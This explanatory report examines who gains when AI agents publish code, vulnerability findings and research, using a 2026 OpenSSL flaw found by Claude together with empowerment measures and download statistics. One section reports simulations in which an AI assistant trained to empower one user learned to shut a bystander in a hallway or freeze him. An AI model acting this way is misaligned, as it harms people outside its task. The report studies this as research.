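# Who gains when AI agents publish code, vulnerability findings and research that anyone can use

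## What is a non-rival public output, and why can nobody list its users?

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching a program's code for flaws. The people and companies who run them publish some of the software, reports of security flaws and research that the agents produce. Anyone may use these public outputs without asking. They are also what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Public outputs make it hard to tell whom AI empowers, meaning who can now bring about things they could not before. A company that rents out an AI model knows roughly who its customers are, but someone who publishes code online doesn't know who uses it. Many of the people whom the code helps or harms never learn that it exists, so an assessor has to infer who they are.

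One example is a flaw in OpenSSL, a library of ready-made code that other programmers build into their software to encrypt data and check digital signatures. In March 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a mistake in the part that checks signed email. A specially made message could cause a program to use memory it had already released, and the program might then crash. OpenSSL (2026) warned that in some programs an attacker might also be able to run their own code on the victim's machine. Calif, a security research firm, checked the finding and reported it to the project, and Igor Ustinov wrote the fix. On 9 June the project published an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw and tells users which corrected version to install. From that day anybody could read what was wrong and see which lines of code had changed.

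### From private report to public record

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security. An exploit is a working method of attacking a program through a vulnerability. Writing an exploit is separate work, and a vulnerability can sit in a program for years, or indefinitely, without anyone doing it. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. The OpenSSL patch added six lines and removed three. The project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, decide whether to accept a patch. In open source, they are often unpaid volunteers.

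A CVE record is a public entry that gives one known vulnerability a standard identifier, so that everyone dealing with the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026), the record for the OpenSSL flaw, lists the versions affected, the type of mistake, several severity ratings, links to patches, and the names of the reporter and the developer who wrote the fix. It also lists products that contain the flawed code, but not who runs them.

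Most finders of security flaws practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. In the version Anthropic (2026) describes, maintainers hear of a finding once someone has validated it, and they get time to issue a fix before the details are published. By OpenSSL's dates, the private period lasted 43 days in this case, though how long it should last is disputed. During that period, somebody could have made a fairly good list of who knew about the flaw. It would have included Anthropic, Calif, the OpenSSL developers and, from 27 May, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux that includes OpenSSL. The list could not have been certain, because a stranger might have found the same flaw and kept quiet. Once the private period ended on 9 June, anyone could learn of the flaw, and nobody could have listed everyone who knew.

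Even the producers' side of this well-documented event has conflicting records. OpenSSL dates the report to 27 April, while Anthropic's own entry, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl*, says it went to the maintainer on 28 May. OpenSSL's date is more likely, since MITRE shows that the CVE number was already reserved on 12 May. OpenSSL credits Thai Duong of Calif, working "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", while Anthropic's entry credits Claude with the discovery and Calif with disclosure and triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. These discrepancies are small and concern a handful of organisations that put their names to the work. The users are harder to list because they did not put their names to anything.

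### Non-rival and non-excludable

Paul Samuelson gave non-rivalry its modern form in 1954, when he defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, applied the concept to ideas, designs and software. A design costs a lot to make but almost nothing to copy. Romer contrasted these goods with a person's ability to add, because someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

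If a security consultant spends an hour on OpenSSL, no other project can have that hour, so her time is rival. The advisory she produces is non-rival because ten million people can read it without using any of it up.

Excludability is a different property, which Richard Musgrave added to the theory in 1959. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer stresses that this depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. His example is program code, which an owner can protect with copyright or encryption. A security report behind a paywall is non-rival, since one subscriber's reading takes nothing from another's, but the publisher can turn away anyone who has not paid. Economists call such a report a club good. A public good in their sense is both non-rival and non-excludable.

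Nobody can list the users of a public output because access to it is unrestricted. Someone who runs a paywall has to know whom to let through, and so ends up with a list of subscribers. A lighthouse, by contrast, serves any ship that passes. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff includes this open access in her definition of a public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside the economists' definition. She says that access to a public good does not depend on any criteria that fix a list of beneficiaries and exclude everyone else.

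Real outputs are often mixed, as the OpenSSL fix was. The project released corrected versions of its five current branches to everybody, but gave those for two older branches, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, to "premium support customers only". The MITRE record links to a public patch for each current branch and to none for the older two. The warning went to everyone, so an organisation that runs version 1.1.1 without a support contract can read that its software is vulnerable, and so can anyone who wants to attack it. A capable programmer might adapt the public patch to the old code, but that takes skill and time, which are rival goods.

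One person's use of a non-rival output leaves just as much for everyone else, but non-rivalry doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. An attacker who studies the advisory doesn't stop the defender from using it, yet may still leave the defender worse off. According to the encyclopedia, nobody can opt out of a public good once it has been produced, either. The owner of an unpatched server, for example, can't opt out of the flaw being publicly known.

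### How the code reaches people who never asked for it

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone run, copy, change and pass on the code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the usual standard for such licences, forbids them to discriminate against any person or group, or to restrict use in any field. A hospital and a gang that extorts money from hospitals have the same permission to run the code, although the criminal law still applies to what the gang does with it. The related Open Definition, which covers open works in general, requires that anyone who receives the work second-hand gets the same rights without having to accept further terms. Under rules like these, users never have to register or contact the publisher.

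When a programmer downloads a library from the project's own site, its developers can see a network address. That address may represent one person, an office of two thousand people, or an automated system that downloads the same file every night. She may well use a package registry instead, a service from which programming tools fetch libraries on command. In that case, the registry's operator sees the request, and the library's developers see at most a download total.

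If the files are also on a mirror, which is a copy on somebody else's server, the publisher can't even count total downloads. Advisories are copied in the same way. The text about the OpenSSL flaw also appears in OpenSSL's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026) on a mirror site, in *CVE-2026-45447* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and in OSV's *CVE-2026-45447*, an entry in a machine-readable database. Someone can read the Spanish copy without contacting any server that OpenSSL runs.

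Users are much harder to identify when a company copies the code into its own product. The MITRE record has nineteen entries for affected Red Hat products. Most are editions of its operating system, but they also include a platform for running other companies' applications. Red Hat's *Bug 2481898 (CVE-2026-45447)* (2026) shows that Red Hat began releasing fixes for some of these on 11 June, two days after the advisory. Red Hat presumably knows who holds its contracts, but OpenSSL does not, and even Red Hat cannot name the account holders of a bank that runs its software.

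A software library such as OpenSSL often ends up inside a device. A manufacturer builds it into the software of a router, a shop sells the router, and a household plugs it in. To list the household as a user, someone would have to know both that this model contains OpenSSL and that the household owns one. The manufacturer knows the first and the household knows the second, but nobody knows both unless the router reports back.

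### Four groups of people

"User" is too imprecise a term for everyone a public output affects. These people fall into four groups, and one person can belong to several.

Readers use the output directly. In the OpenSSL case they include the administrator who checks whether her version is on the list, the student who wants to see what such a mistake looks like, and the attacker who compares the old code with the new. Some readers are programs, such as scanners that query a vulnerability database and raise an alarm. Readers are the users who come to mind first when somebody publishes something, but they are probably a small share of all users.

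Unknowing users run software that contains the output. An office worker whose mail system checks signatures with OpenSSL was exposed to the flaw and then protected by the update without knowing about either, so she could not answer a survey about them.

What someone does with the output can affect people who never download it, so even a complete count of downloads would not include everyone affected. A patient whose records are on a clinic's server is safer if the clinic installs the fix, but the records may end up for sale if an attacker reads the advisory before the clinic does. Economists would call either effect an externality, a consequence for people who took no part in the transaction.

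The fourth group is the people who must do work because the output exists. Ustinov had to write a patch. Red Hat issued nine update notices for this one flaw, and its entry in the MITRE record offers no acceptable workaround, so its customers' administrators had to install an update. These people are easier to find than the other groups because their work leaves signed and dated documents. An assessor who counts only the people who are easiest to find will therefore see much of the work the output creates but few of its gains, most of which go to people who leave no signed record.

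### When many agents publish at once

Listing the users of a public output is hard even with one output and one publisher, and it gets harder when many agents search the same code. In January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve new vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a claim by the security company AISLE that its AI system found all twelve. OpenSSL's June advisory covered eighteen vulnerabilities, reported by about twenty people and teams, and lists more than one independent reporter for six of them. It is unclear how many of those reporters used AI. The advisory mentions Claude in one entry, and seven others credit Alex Gaynor of Anthropic without describing his method.

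Some of the overlap is certainly between companies that use AI to search for flaws. AISLE says that it reported one OpenSSL flaw on 6 January and that Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later. AISLE is describing its own success, but it cites the dates in the official advisory. Findings also overlap within a single programme. In its update of 2 November 2026, Anthropic lowered its published total of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because many duplicated others of its own. If the publisher has trouble counting its outputs, an outsider is unlikely to do better at working out who benefited from each one.

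Outputs also build on one another. The protection that a Red Hat customer received in June depended on Claude's finding, Calif's check, Ustinov's patch and Red Hat's packaging. If any one of these had been missing, the protection would have come later or not at all, so there is no obvious way to say how much of it to credit to the agent. Later searchers, human or agent, can also learn from a published patch what kind of mistake to look for elsewhere.

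The outputs also compete for the same reviewers. Although a report is non-rival, the hour a maintainer spends reading it is rival, like the consultant's hour. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, describes a dozen people finding and reporting the same problem at about the same time with the same tools, which leaves maintainers to sort the new reports from the duplicates. It notes that coordinated disclosure developed over 25 years around the pace at which people work. Between 20 April and 18 May, four separate parties reported one minor flaw in the June advisory to OpenSSL, a crash in the handling of password-encrypted messages. Somebody had to read all four reports, which led to one fix. If each of the four finders counted everyone the fix protects as a user of their report, the total would include the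 same people four times.

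## What does it mean to say that a public output has empowered someone?

A public output empowers someone when it increases what they are able to bring about, whether or not they ever use that ability. Even an accurate count of users would not show how many of them can do something new because of the output. Ability could mean permission, the practical means to get a result, or the number of different outcomes a person can cause, which information theorists have put into a formula. Who gained from the OpenSSL fix of June 2026 depends on which of these meanings is used.

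### Formal access

If permission to use a public output is enough to empower someone, the output empowers everyone who may use it. Anyone may read OpenSSL's advisory and download the patches for its current branches, so by this standard everyone in the world gained equally on 9 June.

An assessor can check formal access easily, by reading the licence and seeing whether the page requires a password. Formal access also matters, because an organisation that runs OpenSSL 1.1.1 without a support contract has no right to the fix for that version, however good its staff are. But a hospital with a security team, a hospital with one part-time technician and somebody who has never heard of OpenSSL can all have the same formal access. If that access were enough to count as empowerment, all three would have gained equally, and there would be nothing left to find out about who gained.

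### Real capability and the resources it needs

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a more demanding account in the 1980s, based on capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines these as the things people can do or be if they so choose, such as being well-nourished or travelling, and contrasts these real freedoms with "mere formal rights and freedoms". People who use Sen's approach in development work understand poverty as a lack of capability and development as the expansion of capability, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Whether someone can turn a resource or a public good into a result depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which writers on the subject call conversion factors.

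For a security fix, the conversion factors are mostly other resources that make the fix more useful, which economists call complements. One is skill, since somebody has to know that the mail system contains OpenSSL, and which version. Somebody also needs time to install the update and restart the system. A careful administrator will want a spare computer to test the update on, and if she wants an AI agent to adapt the patch to an older version, she has to pay for the computing power.

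She also needs the authority to install it. A technician may know what to do and still have to wait for a manager to approve an hour without email. A household with a vulnerable router may have no say if only the manufacturer can change the router's software.

Unlike the patch, each of these resources is rival, and they are poor substitutes for one another. Even a highly skilled technician can't install the patch if her manager refuses. So a publication that is equally open to everyone most helps people who already have the other resources, and it can widen the gap between them and everyone else. An attacker also needs complements, above all the skill to write an exploit, but he doesn't need the hospital's permission. If AI agents make skill cheap to rent, both sides can rent it, but the technician will still need her manager's approval.

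People can gain real capability without having any of these resources themselves. On Sen's account, the office worker who has never heard of the OpenSSL fix still gains when her employer installs it, because she is better able to keep her email private.

### Counting the outcomes a person can cause

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that would apply to any animal, person or robot. Their examples of what it should cover include sugar around a bacterium and money in a bank account, which both give their owner more options. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is:

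E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the action or series of actions the agent takes, and S′ is the later situation, as far as the agent can perceive it. I is mutual information, the average number of bits someone would learn about the action by seeing the outcome. It depends on p(a), the probability that the agent chooses each available action. "Max" is the highest value of I across all possible sets of these probabilities. The measure therefore describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it normally does.

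The mutual information between an agent's action and its outcome is how much learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. If each action has exactly one outcome, learning the action removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information equals the observer's initial uncertainty. That uncertainty is greatest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and for n outcomes it then equals log₂ n bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, conclude that empowerment in such a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

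Suppose a company's email runs on two servers with the flawed version of OpenSSL. Before the fix comes out, the administrator has one choice, whether to keep the email system connected to the internet. She can bring about two outcomes, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once the fix is out, she can also decide for each server whether to install it. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Unreliable actions add less to empowerment. If an installation fails one time in ten and leaves the old version running, the choice of whether to install on one server adds about 0.76 bits instead of 1, because someone who finds the old version can't be sure that the administrator chose to keep it.

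But most of her eight outcomes are worthless to her. She wants the email connected and both servers fixed, but the formula gives the same weight to fixing one server and leaving the other open to attack, or to fixing both and then disconnecting them. If a supplier installs the fix on both servers without asking her, her score stays at 1 bit even though she gets what she wanted.

The result also depends on what counts as a different outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a "sensor" that picks out the features of the future that the agent wants to control. If an assessor looks only at whether the email is connected, the administrator has two outcomes instead of eight, and the fix adds none. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a reader who can turn a page with either hand. Both actions have the same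 outcome unless one also counts what the reader feels and sees while turning the page. They decide to count whatever the agent perceives, which suits a robot better than a hospital, since a break-in can go unnoticed for a long time.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person can score high on the measure without being able to achieve anything she cares about. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. In one version, she has a board of seven switches and may flip one or none each turn. That gives her eight options a turn, worth 3 bits, or 9 bits over three turns, but no switch affects any of her goals. In the other version, the switches do nothing and she can attain whichever goal she likes. Her score is then only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant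 maximising the measure would choose the first version for her.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to make the point, but the two measures also disagree in less contrived cases. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments with no useless switches and ranked 50 situations in each, once by the information-theoretic measure and once by a score that rises with goal attainment. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

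### Putting goals into the measure

Sen's account can have a formula too. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider every goal a person might have and estimate how likely she would be to attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They raise each of these probabilities to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2), add up the results and take the logarithm:

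I = log₂ Σ C²

C is the discounted probability for one goal, and Σ is the sum over all goals. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain again scores 3 bits. Squaring C gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Two certain goals score 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each score 0 bits, since 4 × 0.25 = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so a fix that is too complicated for a technician to install adds little to her score. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems in a simplified world. For real hospitals, it is more useful as a way to organise estimates than as something to calculate. Still, it fits public outputs better than a count of outcomes, because the score depends on whether anybody might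 want the new outcomes.

### The hospital that never read the advisory

Suppose two hospitals run the same vulnerable program, and a criminal has a 2% chance of getting into each within a year, since he might find the flaw by himself. Then someone publishes an advisory about the flaw. One hospital installs the patch, and his chance of getting in there falls to 0.5% rather than zero, because the staff may have missed a machine. The other hospital can't patch, and his chance there rises to 20%, because he now knows where the flaw is.

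The advisory raised the criminal's chance of breaking into the hospital that could not patch by 18 percentage points and lowered his chance at the hospital that patched by 1.5 points, so it both empowered and disempowered him. The hospital that patched is now 99.5% likely to keep him out, up from 98%, while the other has dropped from 98% to 80%. The unpatched hospital lost power although it had read nothing and its staff, equipment and permissions had not changed.

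On the formal account, this hospital gained as much as the other one, because it too may read the advisory. The information-theoretic measure, oddly, can leave out a serious harm. Suppose the hospital can only run the system or switch it off. If the criminal quietly copies every patient's records, the score stays at 1 bit, since anyone can still tell from the outcome what the hospital chose. If he always shuts the system down, a stopped system might be his doing or the hospital's, and the score falls from about 0.93 bits to 0.62. Capability in Sen's sense falls in both cases, because the hospital is less able to protect its patients.

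The example also shows the difference between absolute and relative gains. An absolute gain is measured against what the same actor could do otherwise, and a relative gain against other actors. The hospital that patched gained 1.5 points in absolute terms. It is also now 19.5 points safer than the other hospital, though the two were equally safe before. A third hospital that patches late, leaving the criminal a 5% chance over the year, is much better off than the hospital that could not patch, but worse off than if his chance had stayed at 2%.

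Attackers can also gain or lose relative to each other. A criminal who had already found the flaw and kept it secret loses his lead over other attackers when the advisory appears, and he can no longer use the flaw against hospitals that patch it.

Whether break-ins become rarer overall depends on how many hospitals patch, and how soon. But an assessor can also weigh an 18-point loss against a 1.5-point gain without simply adding them up. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours the weak. Under their scheme, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the combined result, and no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who was equally powerful at the start. Someone who only wants fewer break-ins can reject these moral commitments, but simply adding up the percentages is a moral choice too.

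### Experiments with a bystander

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports something similar in simulations. Each simulation is a small grid world with three characters: a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and they don't compete because both can stand on the same goal square. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, which it estimates by assuming that the user moves at random.

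In one layout, boxes trap the user in a corner. The assistant learned to push a box out of the way to a spot where the box shut the bystander in a hallway. Simply stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns, and it did so more often as training went on. The bystander lost empowerment in all four example layouts, whether the assistant maximised empowerment itself or one of three related measures of the user's options.

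Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the goals and the keys that the two people needed. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box.

As a remedy, they tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user, whom the assistant was there to help, earned less.

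This evidence comes from simulated people in small grids, and Yang and colleagues say that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one character can pass through at a time. An advisory creates no such bottleneck, and it harms a hospital that can't patch only if a criminal reads it. Still, in both cases helping one person can weaken another even when the two aren't competing, and anyone who measures only the effect on the person they meant to help will miss the harm.

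### The counterfactual test

Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant to show that it disempowered the bystander. The bystander's loss is what he could do alongside the reference assistant minus what he can do alongside the trained one. Public outputs need the same kind of comparison. An actor's counterfactual gain is what they can do with the output minus what they could have done without it.

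Comparing the risk after publication with what it would have been without publication often gives a different result from comparing it before and after. Suppose criminals are also searching the hospitals' software, and that without any advisory or patch, the flaws they found privately would have raised the chance of a break-in from 2% to 12% over the year. Publication then added 8 percentage points to the risk at the hospital that can't patch, rather than the 18 that a before-and-after comparison would show. At the hospital that patched, it removed 11.5 points rather than 1.5. The more likely attackers were to find the flaw themselves, the better publication looks for both hospitals, so evidence about that likelihood matters a great deal.

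Under this test, an output can also be popular without empowering anyone. If an AI agent publishes a scanner that does the same job as an existing free one, a million people may download it without being able to do anything new.

An assessor has to specify what would have happened without the OpenSSL advisory. Perhaps nobody would have reported the flaw, or perhaps OpenSSL would have released the fix without explaining it. In the second case, a skilled attacker could still have compared the old code with the new, so the advisory helps him less than it would if the flaw had gone unreported. It may still help administrators a great deal, because they need a reason to update.

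### Why empowerment is neither welfare nor intent

Welfare is how well someone's life goes, which can change without any change in what they are able to do. An administrator who gives up her weekend to install a patch may well be more capable afterward but less happy. Welfare and ability also differ when an ability goes unused. Salge and colleagues open by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open. Similarly, a company that could install a fix but decides not to has still gained the option.

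If a public output improves a criminal's chance of breaking into a hospital's computer systems, an assessor has to count that as empowerment, because it increases what the criminal can bring about. Calling it a gain in welfare would be confusing. Followers of Sen might object to separating empowerment sharply from welfare, since they judge how well people are doing largely by their capabilities, but they have in mind capabilities that belong to a good life.

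Whether an output empowers someone doesn't depend on what the publisher or the reader intends. An advisory meant to protect users can still help attackers. The assistant in the grid world had an objective that left the bystander out, not one that aimed to harm him. A student who learns from a patch how to write an exploit has gained that ability even if she never attacks anyone, so anyone assessing harm has to estimate separately how likely people are to use what they have learned.

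## What traces do users leave, and how much do they show?

Using a public output often leaves a trace, such as a line in a server log. An assessor can use these traces to estimate how far the output has spread, but most of them only record what a computer did. The assessor needs further evidence to work out who was behind the activity and whether they gained any ability they would otherwise have lacked.

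### Downloads

Download counts are the easiest traces to find. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, counts each time its servers successfully send out a package, a bundle of code for others to use. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of the counts, they are much higher than the number of people who installed the package. They include downloads by servers that mirror the registry, by robots that analyse every package, and by build servers, which assemble programs automatically. The counts also miss most reinstalls, because the package usually comes from a copy on the person's own computer. Network addresses don't match people either, since the 3.1 million that contacted npm in March 2016 included some used by robots and some shared by whole universities.

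PyPI, the registry for Python, doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. *PyPI Download Counts*, the message that announced their removal from the website, attributed about a quarter of downloads to one known mirroring script. PyPI still publishes its logs, and the website PyPI Stats summarises them. According to that site, mirrors probably hide some of the use of popular packages, because they don't report how many people download from them, and inflate the counts of rare ones.

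Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, had about 100 million downloads a month in 2025, while its website had 1.2 million visitors. Estève reports in his talk *PyPI in the face* that more than half of the library's downloads on one day in May came from computers running Amazon Linux, an operating system made for Amazon's cloud. The most downloaded version that year dated from Christmas Day 2021. His guess, which he calls wild, is that automated jobs in the cloud keep rebuilding the same software from scratch. But only 10–15% of the downloads were marked as automated builds, so removing those would still leave a total far from a count of people. Scikit-learn also depends on another package, joblib, so joblib should have at least as many downloads. Yet in May 2025 joblib had 87 million and scikit-learn had 102 million, and Estève doesn't claim to know why.

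Small download counts are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) warns that 250 downloads in a new package's first year may look like success but are close to the background level. It also reports that people or their scripts downloaded the package affy twice as often in 2021 as in 2011, although newer methods have largely replaced the laboratory technique it supports. Anyone can also inflate a count on purpose. One programmer used a cloud service to generate almost a million downloads a week for a package with no users.

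Researchers who need download data try to clean it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which reports experiments on whether signs of popularity lead people to download software, excludes known robots and mainly compares medians because the averages vary so widely. Excluding known robots removes the official mirrors, but it can miss a company's automated job, which may use the same installation program as a person. Estève thinks download counts are good enough to show a rough trend but misleading for comparing two packages. So if a scanner published by an AI agent gets 5,000 downloads, the count alone can't show whether 50 people use it or 50,000.

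### Dependency graphs and lists of ingredients

A dependency graph, which shows which packages need which others, can reveal use that people don't know about. For example, a small package called six is among the twenty most downloaded on PyPI. Estève traces its ranking to another package that depends on six and that many popular packages need. Someone who saw only the download count might think that programmers were choosing six themselves.

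Public graphs cover only public code, however. *SpellBound* (2020), which describes a defence against malicious packages with misspelt names, notes that the public number of dependents includes only packages in the same registry that depend on the code directly. If a bank uses a library in a payment program that it never publishes, the program isn't in the graph. Some organisations also keep private forks, or altered copies, of open-source projects. Maintaining these often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to OpenSSF's *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, but someone who studies only the public code wouldn't know that these users exist.

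A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. If a router's manufacturer publishes one, anybody can check whether the router contains OpenSSL and which version. The list doesn't show who owns the router or whether it ever runs the flawed part of the library. Many manufacturers give these lists only to customers or don't make them at all, and automated tools may miss a few lines that a programmer copied by hand. Lists can also use different names for the same component, which makes it hard to count the products that contain it.

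### Updates and scans

Update telemetry is the data a machine sends when it checks for or installs an update. It is more useful for assessing a security fix because it can show how many machines have the corrected version. But large organisations often download an update once and distribute it internally, and cautious administrators switch reporting off. Machines that never check for updates don't appear in the data, although they are the most likely to stay vulnerable. Even a successful installation may not protect anyone yet, because a program that was running before an OpenSSL update, for example, keeps the old code in memory until someone restarts it.

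Internet-wide scans don't depend on users' cooperation. A scanner sends a short request to every public address and records the replies, which often include the name and version of the software. For some flaws, it can also send a harmless test message and check the reply for signs of the flaw. Scans are therefore good for finding unpatched machines, but they don't reach machines behind a firewall, and a whole office may share one address. Version numbers can also mislead. Red Hat often adds a fix to an older version of a program without changing its main version number, so a scan that relied on that number alone would list patched servers as vulnerable. A scan would reveal little about the OpenSSL flaw of June 2026, because the mistake was in the code that checks signed email, which usually runs where such requests can't reach it.

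### Citations and other mentions

The traditional trace of research use is a citation, which shows at least that a named person knew of the work and thought it worth crediting. But people also cite work they barely used and leave out work they relied on. Academics have a professional duty to cite, but engineers who copy a method into a product do not, and criminals have good reason to avoid citing what they used.

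People who maintain scientific software therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Those interviewed for *Guiding Development Work Across a Software Ecosystem by Visualizing Usage Data* (2020) used citations, workshop attendance, mailing list activity, emails, conference conversations and downloads to show funders that their software mattered. That is a reasonable use, but all this evidence comes from people who were willing to be noticed, so collecting more of the same kind doesn't reveal the people who weren't.

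### Decoys and catalogues of attacks

Traces of attackers are found mostly by people looking for them. Security researchers set up honeypots, decoy computers that look vulnerable and have no legitimate users, so almost any contact is suspicious. A honeypot can show when attackers begin to try a published flaw and what method they use. It mainly records attackers who try every address they can find. Someone who wants one particular hospital's records has no reason to touch it, and a skilled attacker may recognise it and leave. One person can also attack from thousands of hijacked machines, so the number of hostile addresses is not a reliable count of attackers.

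Governments and companies also keep catalogues of vulnerabilities that somebody has exploited. The best known belongs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. An entry is good evidence that at least one attacker used the flaw, but it doesn't show how many attackers or victims there were. It also doesn't show whether the attacker learned of the flaw from an advisory or already knew about it, which an assessor would need to know to calculate a counterfactual gain. A flaw missing from the catalogue may be harmless, or an attacker may be using it so quietly that no victim has noticed.

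### Censuses of open-source use

The largest attempts to count use directly are the censuses by Harvard and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The first, in 2015, was a search for critical packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and the second covered the libraries inside applications. *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* (Bly, 2024) describes the third. The data for the third census come from four companies that scan their customers' software for open-source components, and include over 12 million observations of libraries in working applications at more than ten thousand companies.

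Scanner results are much better evidence of use than download counts, because the scanners found the library inside a program that a company runs. The census found that a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used software, that old versions stay in use, and that components need standard names.

The census is still far from a list of users. The scanning companies anonymized their data, and Wheeler (2024), one of the census's authors, says in the announcement *Now available* that the census necessarily undercounts system packages, the ones that come with an operating system. OpenSSL often reaches users this way, so the census is probably least reliable for the kind of library in this report's main example. The scanners' customers are also probably more careful than companies that don't pay to have their software checked, and they are unlikely to include hobbyists, small charities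 or criminals.

### What is the use worth?

Official economic statistics are little help in valuing free software. Standard accounting values assets at the price people pay for them, which for this software is often zero, as Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2021) explain in *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, a study of the web's open-source software. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou instead asked what it would cost to replace the software if it disappeared.

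They combined two sets of data on which packages companies use. The Decoder describes one, from the second census, as covering code that goes into companies' products, and the other as covering code on their websites. The website data come from scans of nearly nine million sites. For each package, the researchers estimated from the number of lines of code how many hours it would take to write again, then priced those hours with wage data from around the world. In simplified form, their two values are:

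Supply-side value = Σ c

Demand-side value = Σ (c × n)

Here c is the cost of writing one package once, n is the number of firms that use it, and Σ sums over all packages. The supply-side value came to $4.15 billion and the demand-side value to $8.8 trillion. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a summary of the paper, gives ranges of $1.2–6.2 billion for the supply side and $2.6–13.2 trillion for the demand side, depending on the assumptions.

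The demand-side value is about 2,100 times the supply-side value because many firms can use the same package. If a package costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 firms use it, its supply-side value is $100,000 and its demand-side value is $200 million, which is what the firms would pay if each wrote its own version. The ratio of 2,100 is therefore the average number of firms using each package, weighted by what the package costs to write.

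That makes the larger figure very sensitive to errors in counting users. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, packages in one programming language, Go, have a demand-side value of over $5 trillion, more than four times that of JavaScript. Yet the two cost about the same to write ($803 million and $758 million). If the data overstate how many firms use a few large Go packages, the total is much too high. Hoffmann and colleagues think their demand-side figure is more likely to be too low, because nobody can find all the open-source software in use.

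Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, argues that if open source vanished, companies wouldn't each rewrite everything, because somebody would write the software once and sell it to the rest. The paper considers this case in an appendix and gets $177 million, about 50,000 times less than $8.8 trillion. Whitacre concludes that without open source companies would spend almost nothing extra on software. That seems too strong, since $177 million is only about 4% of the estimated cost of writing the code once, and it is hard to see how the sellers would stay in business. But he is right that companies wouldn't have to pay $8.8 trillion.

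Both figures are estimates of a counterfactual gain, and they differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what firms would have done without the software. Neither includes what attackers gain, or what households gain beyond the firms' savings. Replacement cost is also a poor guide to the value of what AI agents publish, because if agents make code cheap to write, a library costs less to replace but is just as useful.

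### Why the missing users are different

Whether users leave a trace often depends on what they are doing, so an assessor can't safely assume that untraced users are like traced ones and scale up. A company may hide which software it runs because the information would help attackers and competitors, or because it has broken a licence or left a known flaw unpatched for a year. Companies that talk about their use of open source are therefore likely to be those whose use reflects well on them.

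Attackers have stronger reasons to hide than other users, and they appear in the evidence mainly when someone catches them. Those who get caught are probably clumsier or more indiscriminate than the rest. An attacker who downloads a patch to study it looks the same as an administrator who downloads it to install it. The administrator may later leave more traces, such as an update report or a question on a mailing list, while a careful attacker leaves none until something goes wrong. The evidence therefore has a selection bias that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove.

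### What 300 traced downloads can show

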